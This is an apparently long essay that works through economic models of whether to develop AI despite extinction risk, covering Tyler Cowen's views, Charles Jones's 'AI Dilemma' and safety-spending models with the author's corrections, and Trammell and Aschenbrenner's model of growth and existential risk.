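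Cowen's views on growth support a low estimate of the risk better than his agnosticism does. He doubts that intelligence accomplishes very much on its own. He told Patel that the returns to IQ in the labour market are amazingly low, and that successful people combine intelligence with many other strengths. Mowshowitz's argument depends on the opposite belief, that greater intelligence leads to control. If Cowen is right, a superintelligent machine might have about as much trouble getting its way as a brilliant person does in a university.

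However, many of his bottlenecks slow only people who wait for permission. The need for regulatory approval can delay the sale of a cure, for example, but not the release of a pathogen. One of his earlier arguments is also weaker now. In an interview before GPT-4's release, he told Jon Baskin of the magazine *The Point* that he had never been convinced that AI would destroy the world, because a language model only makes predictions and does not interact with the physical world in a way that would let it do so. By 2026 he was telling Sana's founder that some lawyers would get rich running companies with AI agents.

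### Growth's defenders in 2026

In 2026, Cowen has worried mostly about how people will cope with AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports his view that the hard part is adjusting to a new reality, not mass unemployment. Cowen returned to EconTalk in February 2026, and the Hoover Institution (2026) describes him as optimistic about AI in higher education and unworried about its effects on work.

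In the Sana interview he returned to his old suspicion that talk of doom makes AI more dangerous. He asked listeners to imagine parents talking in the kitchen at night about their fear that their child will grow up to be Hitler. Most such children would turn out fine, he said, but the parents would be raising the odds of something bad. He argued that because AI systems learn from what people write, people should write about how things can go well. The analogy assumes that an AI's character could go wrong and that its upbringing matters, which is much of what alignment researchers believe. It is a reason to be careful about training data, but little reason to stop studying how AI might fail.

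Cowen also signed a statement in 2026 with Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and hundreds of others, according to a Cato Institute podcast. By host Ryan Bourne's summary, the signatories agree that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that it could bring great riches and large-scale job losses, and that economists and policymakers must act now to understand it and to build "incentives, guardrails and institutions" that steer it. The statement is about economic disruption, so it is weak evidence of Cowen's view of extinction, but it does support steering AI, which is a milder policy than going full steam ahead.

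The economist John Cochrane, Bourne's guest, defended growth more strictly than Cowen now does. He thinks that when governments steer a technology, they almost always slow it down to protect somebody. He cites nuclear power and Europe's rejection of genetically modified food, and says that slowing AI in the United States would not slow it in China. If regulators had to approve AI models before release, he expects they would use the power to censor. Early airplanes were dangerous too, he says, but Orville Wright didn't need a regulator to tell him how to fly them. He wants advocates of regulation to identify a market failure first, and to wait until harms appear.

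Cochrane was talking mainly about jobs, where his advice has some force because governments can respond to unemployment after it appears. The advice does not carry over to extinction because nobody would be left to learn from it, as engineers learn from a plane crash and build a better plane. The market failure is also easy to identify, because a company that risks everyone's lives keeps most of the profit if things go well and bears only a tiny part of the loss if they don't.

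### Testing Cowen against his own rule

Cowen gives special weight to avoiding extinction and would refuse to bet the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49. He could still consistently support going ahead with AI if the risk is small enough. The acceptable risk depends on how large AI's benefits are, and his forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth allows a rough estimate.

The table shows the largest one-time extinction risk that a planner should accept in exchange for the extra growth. The figures are not Cowen's, but they use his 800-year horizon. The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier calculation of how much risk extra growth is worth. Putting extra weight on extinction, which the figures leave out, would lower them all.

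| How long AI adds half a point to growth | Life keeps improving as income grows | Life can become at most twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| For good | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| For 40 years | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Anyone who shares Alexander's 33 percent estimate should refuse in every case. Someone who puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent should accept only if the faster growth lasts for centuries and life keeps improving with it. Cowen doubts the second condition. He told Wiblin that life might become about twice as good. On his views, the benefits of growth justify going ahead only if the risk is about 2 percent or lower, and he has never said that it is.

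The choice is also rarely between AI and no AI, and the planner would lose very little if the extra growth came five years later. Even in the case most favourable to AI, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by 0.16 percentage points. Cowen's growth forecast therefore gives almost no reason to oppose a slowdown that improves safety even slightly. If he opposes one, he must think it would fail or help China.

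His other rule supports the same conclusion. He conceded to Wiblin in 2018 that growth maximization gives no guidance if civilization will probably end soon, and that people must then fall back on rules about right and wrong. Such rules seem unlikely to favour AI developers, because building a technology that may kill everyone exposes billions of people to a risk they have not accepted. Cowen treats rights as nearly absolute but has not listed them, so he could deny that this violates one. The essay does not address this question.

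Cowen has given three reasons to go ahead with AI. He has said that the probability of catastrophe is low, he has refused to estimate it, and he has said that there is no alternative. The refusal to estimate is the weakest reason, and it undercuts his own rule, because nobody can reject a bet for its bad odds while denying that it has odds. The low probability would be enough on its own, but he asserts it more than he argues for it. His case depends mainly on the lack of alternatives. He gave this reason at St Andrews after granting the case for the magic wand, and it matches what he said in 2018 about the hobbit society. But he rejected the hobbit society because abolishing industry everywhere would require totalitarian rule. Slowing a few companies is a much smaller task, though it may still be too hard if China will not do the same.

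Mowshowitz, by contrast, sees the essay as *Stubborn Attachments* applied to AI, arguing that because people can't steer the distant future, they should promote growth and trust that more prosperity will mean more value. He also sees in it the idea that the end of the stable era may be dangerous enough to justify a substantial risk of ruin. This is close to saying that stagnation is the greater danger. The essay gives that view some support, because Cowen wonders whether a society that turns away from more intelligence might perish with or without AI. Cowen had also recommended Aschenbrenner's work under the title *Stagnation is the real risk*.

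That reading fits poorly with his forecast. If AI adds half a point to growth, the United States without AI would still grow at its usual 2 percent a year, which is not stagnation. The argument works only if AI raises growth much more than that or removes dangers that nothing else can remove. The conclusion also depends on whether the planner counts the people whom faster medical progress would save, whom the table above leaves out. If AI could cure most diseases within 40 years, many people now alive would die because of a delay. Jones included both faster growth and longer lives when he asked how much existential risk is worth accepting for AI.

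## 2023 to 2025: Charles Jones on whether to use AI and what to spend on safety

Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper from November 2023, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the American average, and works out how large a risk of extinction that growth would justify. He chose a high figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In the kind of growth model he uses, 10 percent growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

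He had presented the argument in an online lecture that May. According to Markus Academy's notes (2023), he compared AI with nuclear weapons, which also carry some chance of extinction but don't offer the same enormous benefits. He also thought AI would be harder to keep from spreading.

### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years to run an AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, and there is a hazard rate δ of everyone being killed. After T years, consumption per person is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics easy, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

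A social planner chooses T. Running the AI a little longer costs δ times the value of everyone's remaining life and gains g times everyone's consumption, so the planner should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they multiply the gains and the losses equally. The rule is the Russian roulette comparison from *Life and Growth*, applied to a technology that society can turn off.

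Suppose consumption grows at a rate g of 10 percent a year and the annual extinction risk δ is 1 percent. The planner then stops using AI when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from about 6 today. With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises by the natural logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the probability that humanity survives those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. With gamma at 2, the value of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer, which takes four and a half years, and the probability of survival is 96 percent.

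| Gamma | Years of use | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The row for 1.5 is not in the paper but follows from the same formula. It matters because many estimates of gamma are close to 1.5. Most of the fall in accepted risk occurs as gamma rises from 1 to 1.5, so the high accepted risk in the top row depends on utility being almost exactly logarithmic.

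Jones says that his hazard rates are completely made up, and the results are very sensitive to them. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is already below today's value of life of 6, so the planner never turns the AI on. This result also depends on the starting value of life. If it is 4.5, which follows from the consumption data in his 2025 paper, a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI with the 2 percent hazard rate for 5 years. The planner would run the safer AI, with the 1 percent rate, for 55 years, at a 42 percent risk of extinction.

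Under logarithmic utility, the planner also accepts more total risk when the AI is safer, because the planner uses it for much longer. Jones does not discuss this odd result. If δ falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, the planner uses the AI for 140 years and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange for a millionfold rise in consumption. With gamma at 2, the planner never accepts more than about 5.4 percent in total, whatever the hazard. Few people would think a millionfold rise in consumption worth an even chance of extinction, so there is good reason not to trust logarithmic utility at these scales.

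By the same rule, an AI that adds only half a percentage point to growth, as Cowen expects, is worth using if its hazard is below one sixth of half a percent, or about 1 in 1,200 a year.

Richer and poorer people would disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on the odds. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times. If g/δ is 5, the poorer person wants to run the AI and the richer one doesn't. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that poor countries may therefore tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Extinction would also kill the people who would have refused the gamble, so whoever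 tolerates the most risk may end up deciding for everyone.

### Infinite growth and longer lives

The richer model in the same paper spreads growth over time and turns the decision into a single choice. Society either adopts AI for good or never does. Adopting it carries a one-time probability of killing everyone, and the planner accepts any risk up to

1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

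Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme version of what economists call a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner's effective discount rate is 1 percent plus the death rate. The table shows the largest risk the planner accepts.

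| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so infinite consumption is worth little more than 10 percent growth. When gamma is 1 or lower, any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds the second result unappealing and takes it as support for using higher values of gamma.

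The ceiling may be too strict, however. The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that unlimited wealth can buy a better life today than it could have 1,000 years ago, because people have since invented new things to buy. If AI speeds up invention, it may raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it, and the lower rows would then understate what AI is worth.

Lower mortality changes the results far more than growth does. With gamma at 2, an AI that halved the death rate without raising growth would still justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since a person can die either of cancer or because of AI. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but an extra year of life keeps its value.

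When the death rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, the effective discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. This raises the value of a constant level of well-being that lasts forever from 50 years of that well-being to about 67. The future becomes a third more valuable, so the planner can give up a quarter of that higher value and break even.

In this version of the model, part of the gain comes from extra people. The birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and the planner counts everyone's welfare. The extra people matter more when the planner discounts the future very little. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate to about half a percent without AI and almost zero with it, the accepted risk for infinite consumption with gamma at 2 rises from 30 to 91 percent. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, the same change in discounting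 lowers the accepted risk from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction would destroy more and infinite consumption still provides only a finite benefit.

Jones offers a check that doesn't need a growing population. If the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts anything, doubling the length of every life justifies a 50 percent risk. He changed the model again before *The AI Dilemma* (2024) appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In the revised model, which Houlden (2024) explains in a forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, people discount their own later years by 1 percent a year, while the planner can weigh future generations however it likes. A life twice as long is then worth a third more to each person, and the accepted risk is about 25 percent. Since every generation gains the same third, this figure doesn't depend on how much the planner cares about later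 ones. Jones (2025) notes in his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that it holds even if the planner doesn't discount future generations at all.

This is the best support that the models offer for Cowen's advice to go ahead, since he expects that within about 40 years medicine will cure nearly everything that kills people. But the model, like the earlier calculation from Cowen's growth forecast, compares AI now with no AI ever, and it assumes that without AI the death rate never improves. The acceptable risk is again much lower if waiting is an option. With 10 percent growth, half the deaths and gamma at 2, the accepted risk is 29 percent. If the same AI would be available without any danger 20 years later, Jones's formula implies that the planner should accept a risk of only about 10 percent to have it now, or about 3 percent if the delay is five years. These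 figures count everyone who will ever live. People alive today would lose more by waiting, as Bostrom later stressed in a paper on when to build superintelligence. Jones says that it may be best to delay AI until further work can't make it any safer, and to use calculations like his only then.

### Ordinary growth, pauses and population

Houlden's post also changes the simple model. In Jones's version, consumption stops growing once society turns the AI off. Houlden assumes that it grows 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and he lets the danger accumulate while the AI runs. With 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent hazard, the planner now runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37 when gamma is close to 1, and never turns it on when gamma is 2 or 3. The 2 percent growth makes much less difference if AI brings 30 percent growth.

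The discount rate dropped out of Jones's rule, but it matters under Houlden's assumptions. With logarithmic utility, a year of AI raises consumption in every later year 8 percent above what it would otherwise have been. It also puts at risk a future in which people were going to get richer anyway. Someone who discounts that future less values it more, and the planner turns the AI on only if the discount rate on well-being is above 1 percent a year. Cowen's rate is at or near zero. Unless AI also lengthens lives, someone with his view of the future should refuse to turn it on, even in the case that looked most favourable to AI.

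Houlden next considers a six-month pause that lowers the AI's yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He assumes 30 percent growth once the AI is running. The pause is worthwhile only if gamma is close to 1 and either the planner discounts little or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. In the other cases it lowers that value by up to about 0.4 percent.

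He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At 10 percent, a 5-year pause lowers the hazard from 1 to 0.6 percent and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. His original results favoured pausing only when gamma was close to 1 or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he added a note saying that an error in his code had produced choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in further cases.

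The correction matters a good deal. With gamma at 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a hazard that falls 10 percent a year, the best pause on his assumptions is around 15 years, and it raises the value of the future by about 1 percent. A commonly used value of gamma therefore favours a long pause, provided that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden warns that a pause achieves nothing without investment in safety.

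The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, instead lets AI raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If AI can double lifespans and produce infinite growth, it can presumably affect birth rates too, and AI systems might themselves count as people. This change raises the accepted risk from 30 to 52 percent. When the population grows faster than the planner discounts the future, the accepted risk passes 100 percent, which is meaningless as a probability, because the total value of the future is then infinite. A society that kept making decisions this way would almost certainly destroy itself.

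To avoid this, harsimony assigns each additional person less value as the population grows. Making value proportional to the logarithm of the population lowers the accepted risk to 36 percent, and a more sharply curved function lowers it to 8 percent. The 36 percent figure looks unreliable because the formula in the post gives more than 50 percent for the same growth rates. The formula also sets the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so it gives no value to the people alive at the start. The 8 percent figure uses today's actual population, at which additional people add hardly any value, and is close to the 7 percent that Jones finds for infinite consumption when AI doesn't lengthen lives.

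By harsimony's count, the median published estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is 25 percent, so a planner who trusted most of these versions would go ahead. But the highest acceptable risk ranges from 8 to 52 percent depending only on how much an additional person is worth, which philosophers have disagreed about for decades.

### The Covid comparison

Both versions of *The A.I. Dilemma* leave out what people could do to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much a country should spend to lower the danger. He first thought the question was too open-ended for economics, but the Covid-19 pandemic changed his mind.

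Covid had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans responded by giving up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by staying home and closing businesses. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. The 4 percent was not necessarily the right amount. In earlier work, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that, at a mortality rate of 0.44 percent, Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid Covid altogether.

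Covid mostly killed older people with fewer years left to lose, so an equal chance of dying in an AI-caused extinction is worse and justifies more spending to prevent it. But the benefit of that spending is less certain, because people knew that staying home would slow the virus, while nobody knows how much a billion dollars of AI safety research would reduce the risk.

Jones's more general argument values a life at $10 million, which implies that an American should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. If the danger arrives within two decades, that comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP each year, before adjusting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk. Jones puts no value on future generations here, so his case for safety spending, unlike Cowen's case for growth, doesn't require caring about the distant future.

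### How much the model says to spend

In the model, one representative person divides income between consumption and safety for T years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. With no safety spending, the probability of extinction is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that probability, and each full year's GDP spent on safety removes a fraction ξ of the remaining removable risk.

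In the baseline, the period is 10 years, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Gamma is 2, and a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The person spends more until the last dollar does as much good as safety as it would as consumption. Jones writes this condition as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of life

Here, s is the share of GDP spent on safety, δ is the risk that remains, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If η is only 0.01 and δ is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

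Solving the full model gives a much larger answer. The person spends 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the share would be 5.9 percent. If the person also gave some weight to one future generation as large as the present population, it would be 29.5 percent. Jones changes one assumption at a time, and the share is above 5 percent in every case. More effective spending can lower the best share. If a year's GDP removed 80 percent of the removable risk, it would be 12.5 percent, because less money would be needed.

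Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with δ₀ anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. Allowing risks of up to 10 percent raised the average to 20.7 percent and reduced the share of runs with no spending to 13 percent.

### When the answer is zero

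Spending nothing on safety is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of it. According to Jones, this happens when ξ × T × W is below 1, where W is what a person would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all of the removable risk. In the baseline W is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall below 1 if spending were five times less effective, or if the original risk were cut to 0.1 percent.

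The factor of 10 does not seem to belong in this test. By the definition of ξ, spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. A person who would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of that risk should pay only about 0.3 to remove half, and so should refuse to spend a full year's GDP. The 10 appears because the model treats a cost that lasts ten years as if it lasted one, while it measures the value of life in single years.

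The baseline result also looks wrong when its costs and benefits are compared in dollars. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs each person about $88,000, or 1.6 years of consumption at Jones's figure of $56,000 a year. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The table compares the model's results with those from the same equations when all ten years of spending count. The corrected figures and the two rows for higher risks are not Jones's.

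| Case | Share of GDP in Jones's model | Share when all ten years of cost count |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Some weight on one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

With the correction, someone who ignores future generations should spend nothing unless the original risk is above about 2.4 percent. Large spending still makes sense at the 5 or 10 percent risk that surveyed AI researchers typically estimate, but the case then depends on trusting their estimates. This is a weaker case than Jones made in an interview published by Stanford GSB in January 2026, where he said that even a 1 percent probability justifies economically large action. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), also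 keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

A more modest claim from Jones's slides still holds after the correction: it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, about $100 billion. The economist Joshua Gans, whose *I think we will be ok* describes Jones's paper as central to the discussion of whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone, also singles out this figure. If each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States is valued at $10 million, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total. The $100 billion is therefore worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 34,000. If the risk is 1 percent, that means removing only 0.3 percent of it.

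The main uncertainty is whether it could do that. Jones's baseline implies that $100 billion would remove only about 0.1 percent of the risk, which is why the corrected answer is zero. This seems too pessimistic about the first dollars. The baseline assumes that a tiny budget reduces risk no more per dollar than one many times larger, but when a field has received little money, the cheapest and most promising work usually remains to be done. Jones offers no evidence on this point and instead tries a wide range of values.

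Jones is more definite that AI companies will not spend enough on their own. In the Stanford GSB interview he calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps racing because it thinks that slowing down alone would not prevent a catastrophe and that it may be safer than its rivals. He suggests taxing the specialized chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. He also imagines international agreements like those that limit nuclear weapons, though he doubts they would work as well for a technology that billions of people can use.

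## 2024 to 2025: when faster technology lowers total risk

Jones compares a world with AI to a world without it, and in the world without it technology never kills everyone. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner think this assumption prejudges the answer. Nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens already exist, so a society that stopped inventing things today would still face their danger every year for as long as it lasted. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) keeps the title of Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper but replaces its model. They conclude that people who care about long-term survival should usually favour faster technology. They revised the argument in December 2025.

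This case against stopping, like the one in the 2020 model, depends on how dangerous existing technology is. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, so a society that had stopped before inventing anything that could destroy it might have lasted a very long time. A society that stopped now would last only 1,000 years on average, given the 0.1 percent annual hazard they assume for today.

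*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, supports them with an example from the writer Lewis Anslow. Opponents of nuclear power did not campaign for coal, but demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more coal. The example is a good warning about blocking one technology while everything else keeps advancing, but it is less relevant to slowing everything at once.

### Less time at each dangerous level

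The simplest version of the model leaves out policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology:

δₜ = δ(Aₜ)

Here δₜ is the hazard rate in year t, and Aₜ is a single number for everything people know how to do in that year. A higher Aₜ may bring new dangers, such as easier ways to make a pathogen, and new protections, such as faster vaccines. The function δ gives the net effect on the hazard rate. The chance of lasting forever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of all the yearly hazards.

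That sum can also run over levels of technology instead of years. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time civilization spends at that level, which is shorter when technology advances faster. In symbols, X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA, where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances.

Suppose humanity must pass through a range of technology levels that carry a hazard of 1 percent a year, after which it is safe. If this takes 50 years, the yearly hazards add up to 0.5, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. If humanity passes through the same levels twice as fast, the hazards add up to 0.25, and the chance of survival rises to 78 percent.

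As in the 2020 model, faster technological progress can raise the yearly risk for a while even though it lowers total risk, and a jump in technology that later reverses can raise total risk.

If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that someone who cares only whether civilization survives forever then loses nothing from faster progress, though it may bring the catastrophe sooner.

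A permanent acceleration in technology can sometimes save a civilization that would otherwise be doomed. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology advances by the same amount every century, the hazard falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its starting level after one, two and three centuries, which is too slow for the civilization to survive forever. If technology instead grows with the square of time, the hazard falls to a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth over the same periods. The yearly risks then add up to 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever is about 90 percent.

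Returning the world to an earlier state helps only if it stays there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but the world would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization again. If this happened enough times, they say, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

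The argument so far gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, people who speed it up for the sake of safety are acting on what the paper calls "blind hope".

### More safety from a richer society

Their answer is that richer societies will choose to be safer. They let technology raise the hazard by default and give a social planner a way to lower it:

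δₜ = δ̄ × Aₜ^α × xₜ^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Aₜ | Level of technology, measured by what people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety | Grows 2 percent a year |
| xₜ | Share of that possible consumption people actually enjoy, from 0 to 1 | Chosen by the planner |
| δ̄ | Constant that sets the overall scale of the danger | 0.00012 |
| α (alpha) | Percentage by which the hazard rises when technology improves by 1 percent | 1 |
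| β (beta) | Percentage by which the hazard falls when people give up 1 percent of consumption | 2 |
| γ (gamma) | Curvature of utility | 1.5 |
| ρ (rho) | Planner's discount rate on well-being | 2 percent |

People lower x by banning risky production methods or by paying for protection such as pandemic detection. With the values in the table, doubling technology doubles the hazard if nobody reacts, and halving consumption cuts the hazard to a quarter.

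The planner gives up consumption until the last sacrifice costs as much as it is worth. Consuming 1 percent less costs c^(1−γ)/100 units of utility, where c is consumption. It also lowers the hazard by β percent, which is worth βδv/100, where v is the value of the whole future. Setting these equal gives

δ = c^(1−γ)/(β × v)

When gamma is above 1, the numerator of this fraction shrinks as people get richer, because 1 percent of their income matters less to them. The value of the future does not shrink, so the hazard falls. With gamma at 1.5, every doubling of consumption lowers the hazard by at least 29 percent.

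With logarithmic utility, the numerator is always 1, so the hazard falls only as fast as the value of the future grows. That is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. With gamma below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level.

Long-run survival also requires beta to exceed alpha. In that case, society can become safer as technology improves by holding consumption constant and spending the whole gain on safety. If beta is no larger than alpha, people can avoid catastrophe only by cutting consumption towards zero, which the paper regards as another way of destroying civilization. The paper also assumes that beta is above 1, so additional safety spending has diminishing returns.

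The same comparison explains why the hazard rises at first. In the simulation, year 1 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. Giving up 1 percent of consumption today would lower the yearly hazard from about 0.1 to 0.098 percent, a benefit worth only about half the consumption given up. So the planner gives up nothing until about 2049, and the hazard rises 2 percent a year. After that, the planner starts spending on safety, which brings the hazard down.

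The authors concede that it is unappealing for the hazard to rise only while nobody makes any sacrifice. They say a small change to the formula would produce some early spending without affecting the long run.

Faster growth helps this planner in two ways. Society spends less time at each level of technology, as in the simpler model. People who expect faster growth also value the future more, so they spend more on safety now, before they are any richer. Both effects occur even if the planner cares little about distant generations.

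In the simulation, civilization has about a 65 percent chance of long-run survival from today. If technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead and then keeps growing at its usual rate, civilization avoids ten years of risk, and its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

With the same numbers, the leap lowers the chance of survival by up to half a percentage point over the next few decades and raises it only after about a century. For roughly the first 260 years, stopping all progress would be safer than continuing. These figures follow from the paper's parameters but do not appear in it. Both periods fall well within the 700 or 800 years that Cowen expects civilization to last, so the new simulation supports growth over his horizon, which the 2020 one probably did not.

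About nine tenths of the remaining risk in the simulation comes after the hazard has started to decline, because the decline is only about half a percent a year. The time of perils in this model therefore lasts for centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that permanently raising the level of technology affects safety policy and survival much as cutting the discount rate by an equal percentage would. This is roughly right for policy but not for survival, at least with their parameters. Doubling technology lowers the later hazard by about 13 percent, while halving the discount rate lowers it by about 43 percent.

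Survival also depends on endless growth. With the simulation's values, technology must eventually grow faster than the fifth power of time, or the hazard falls too slowly. Steady percentage growth is easily fast enough, but it can't continue forever on a finite planet. If technology stopped improving after another 1,000 years, the hazard would stay at about 1 in 36,000 a year, which would still allow a long future but not an endless one.

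The philosopher David Thorstad had criticized the 2020 model, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. He objected that it treated consumption as the source of danger, when new technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. He also doubted that having more people work on safety would be enough to reduce those risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model withstands his criticism.

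It does so only in part. Since x is consumption divided by technology, their formula is the same as δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β, where C is consumption. If people double their technology but consume no more, the hazard halves. So the danger still comes from using technology, and people can always remove it by using less. This describes carbon emissions fairly well, but not a published recipe for a pathogen, which stays dangerous however little anyone consumes. Thorstad's doubt about whether more effort would be enough also remains, because the authors assume it would be when they set β above α.

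### Danger from the advance itself

All of this concerns state risk, the danger that builds up with each year spent at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes with each step of advance, however long the step takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes cases in which people must accept more of one to reduce the other. For example, a geoengineering project might permanently reduce the risk from climate change but cause a disaster if botched, while waiting would prolong the original danger. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a frontier virology lab and "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as examples of transition risk.

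They model it by letting the hazard depend on the speed of technology as well:

δₜ = δ̄ × Aₜ^α × Ȧₜ^ζ × xₜ^β

The new exponent, zeta (ζ), measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If zeta is 0, only state risk exists. If zeta is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so total risk stays the same. Jones's models implicitly set zeta to 1. If zeta is above 1, the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, so going faster increases total risk.

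The table applies this to the earlier crossing, in which 50 years at an annual hazard of 1 percent, with safety policy unchanged, leave a 61 percent chance of survival.

| Zeta | Yearly hazard at double speed | Sum over 25 years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.35 | 70% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 2.8% | 0.71 | 49% |
| 2 | 4% | 1 | 37% |

The case for speed is therefore weaker for transition risk. Stopping altogether also has a different effect if there is only transition risk, because a society that never takes the remaining steps faces no further danger. But if a society is certain to take them all eventually, it can only choose how fast to take them.

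Safety policy makes it even more likely that faster technology lowers total risk. A planner who is already giving up consumption for safety gives up more when a period becomes more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration then lowers total risk as long as zeta is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with their values of β and γ. The threshold is still 1 until the planner begins giving up consumption for safety, which happens in about 2049 in their simulation.

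The planner's response can be very large. In the last row of the table, where zeta is 2, with beta at 2 and gamma at 1.5, the same doubling of speed raises survival to about 72 percent instead of lowering it to 37 percent, if the value of the future stays the same. But people must cut their consumption by 43 percent throughout the fast period, and voters seem very unlikely to agree to that during a technological boom.

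The result also depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases covers every risky biological experiment under way, so running the experiments at the same time saves money. The paper acknowledges that its formula overstates this advantage, because every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The same is probably true of AI. A reliable test for deceptive behaviour could help every developer, but each would have to secure its own computers.

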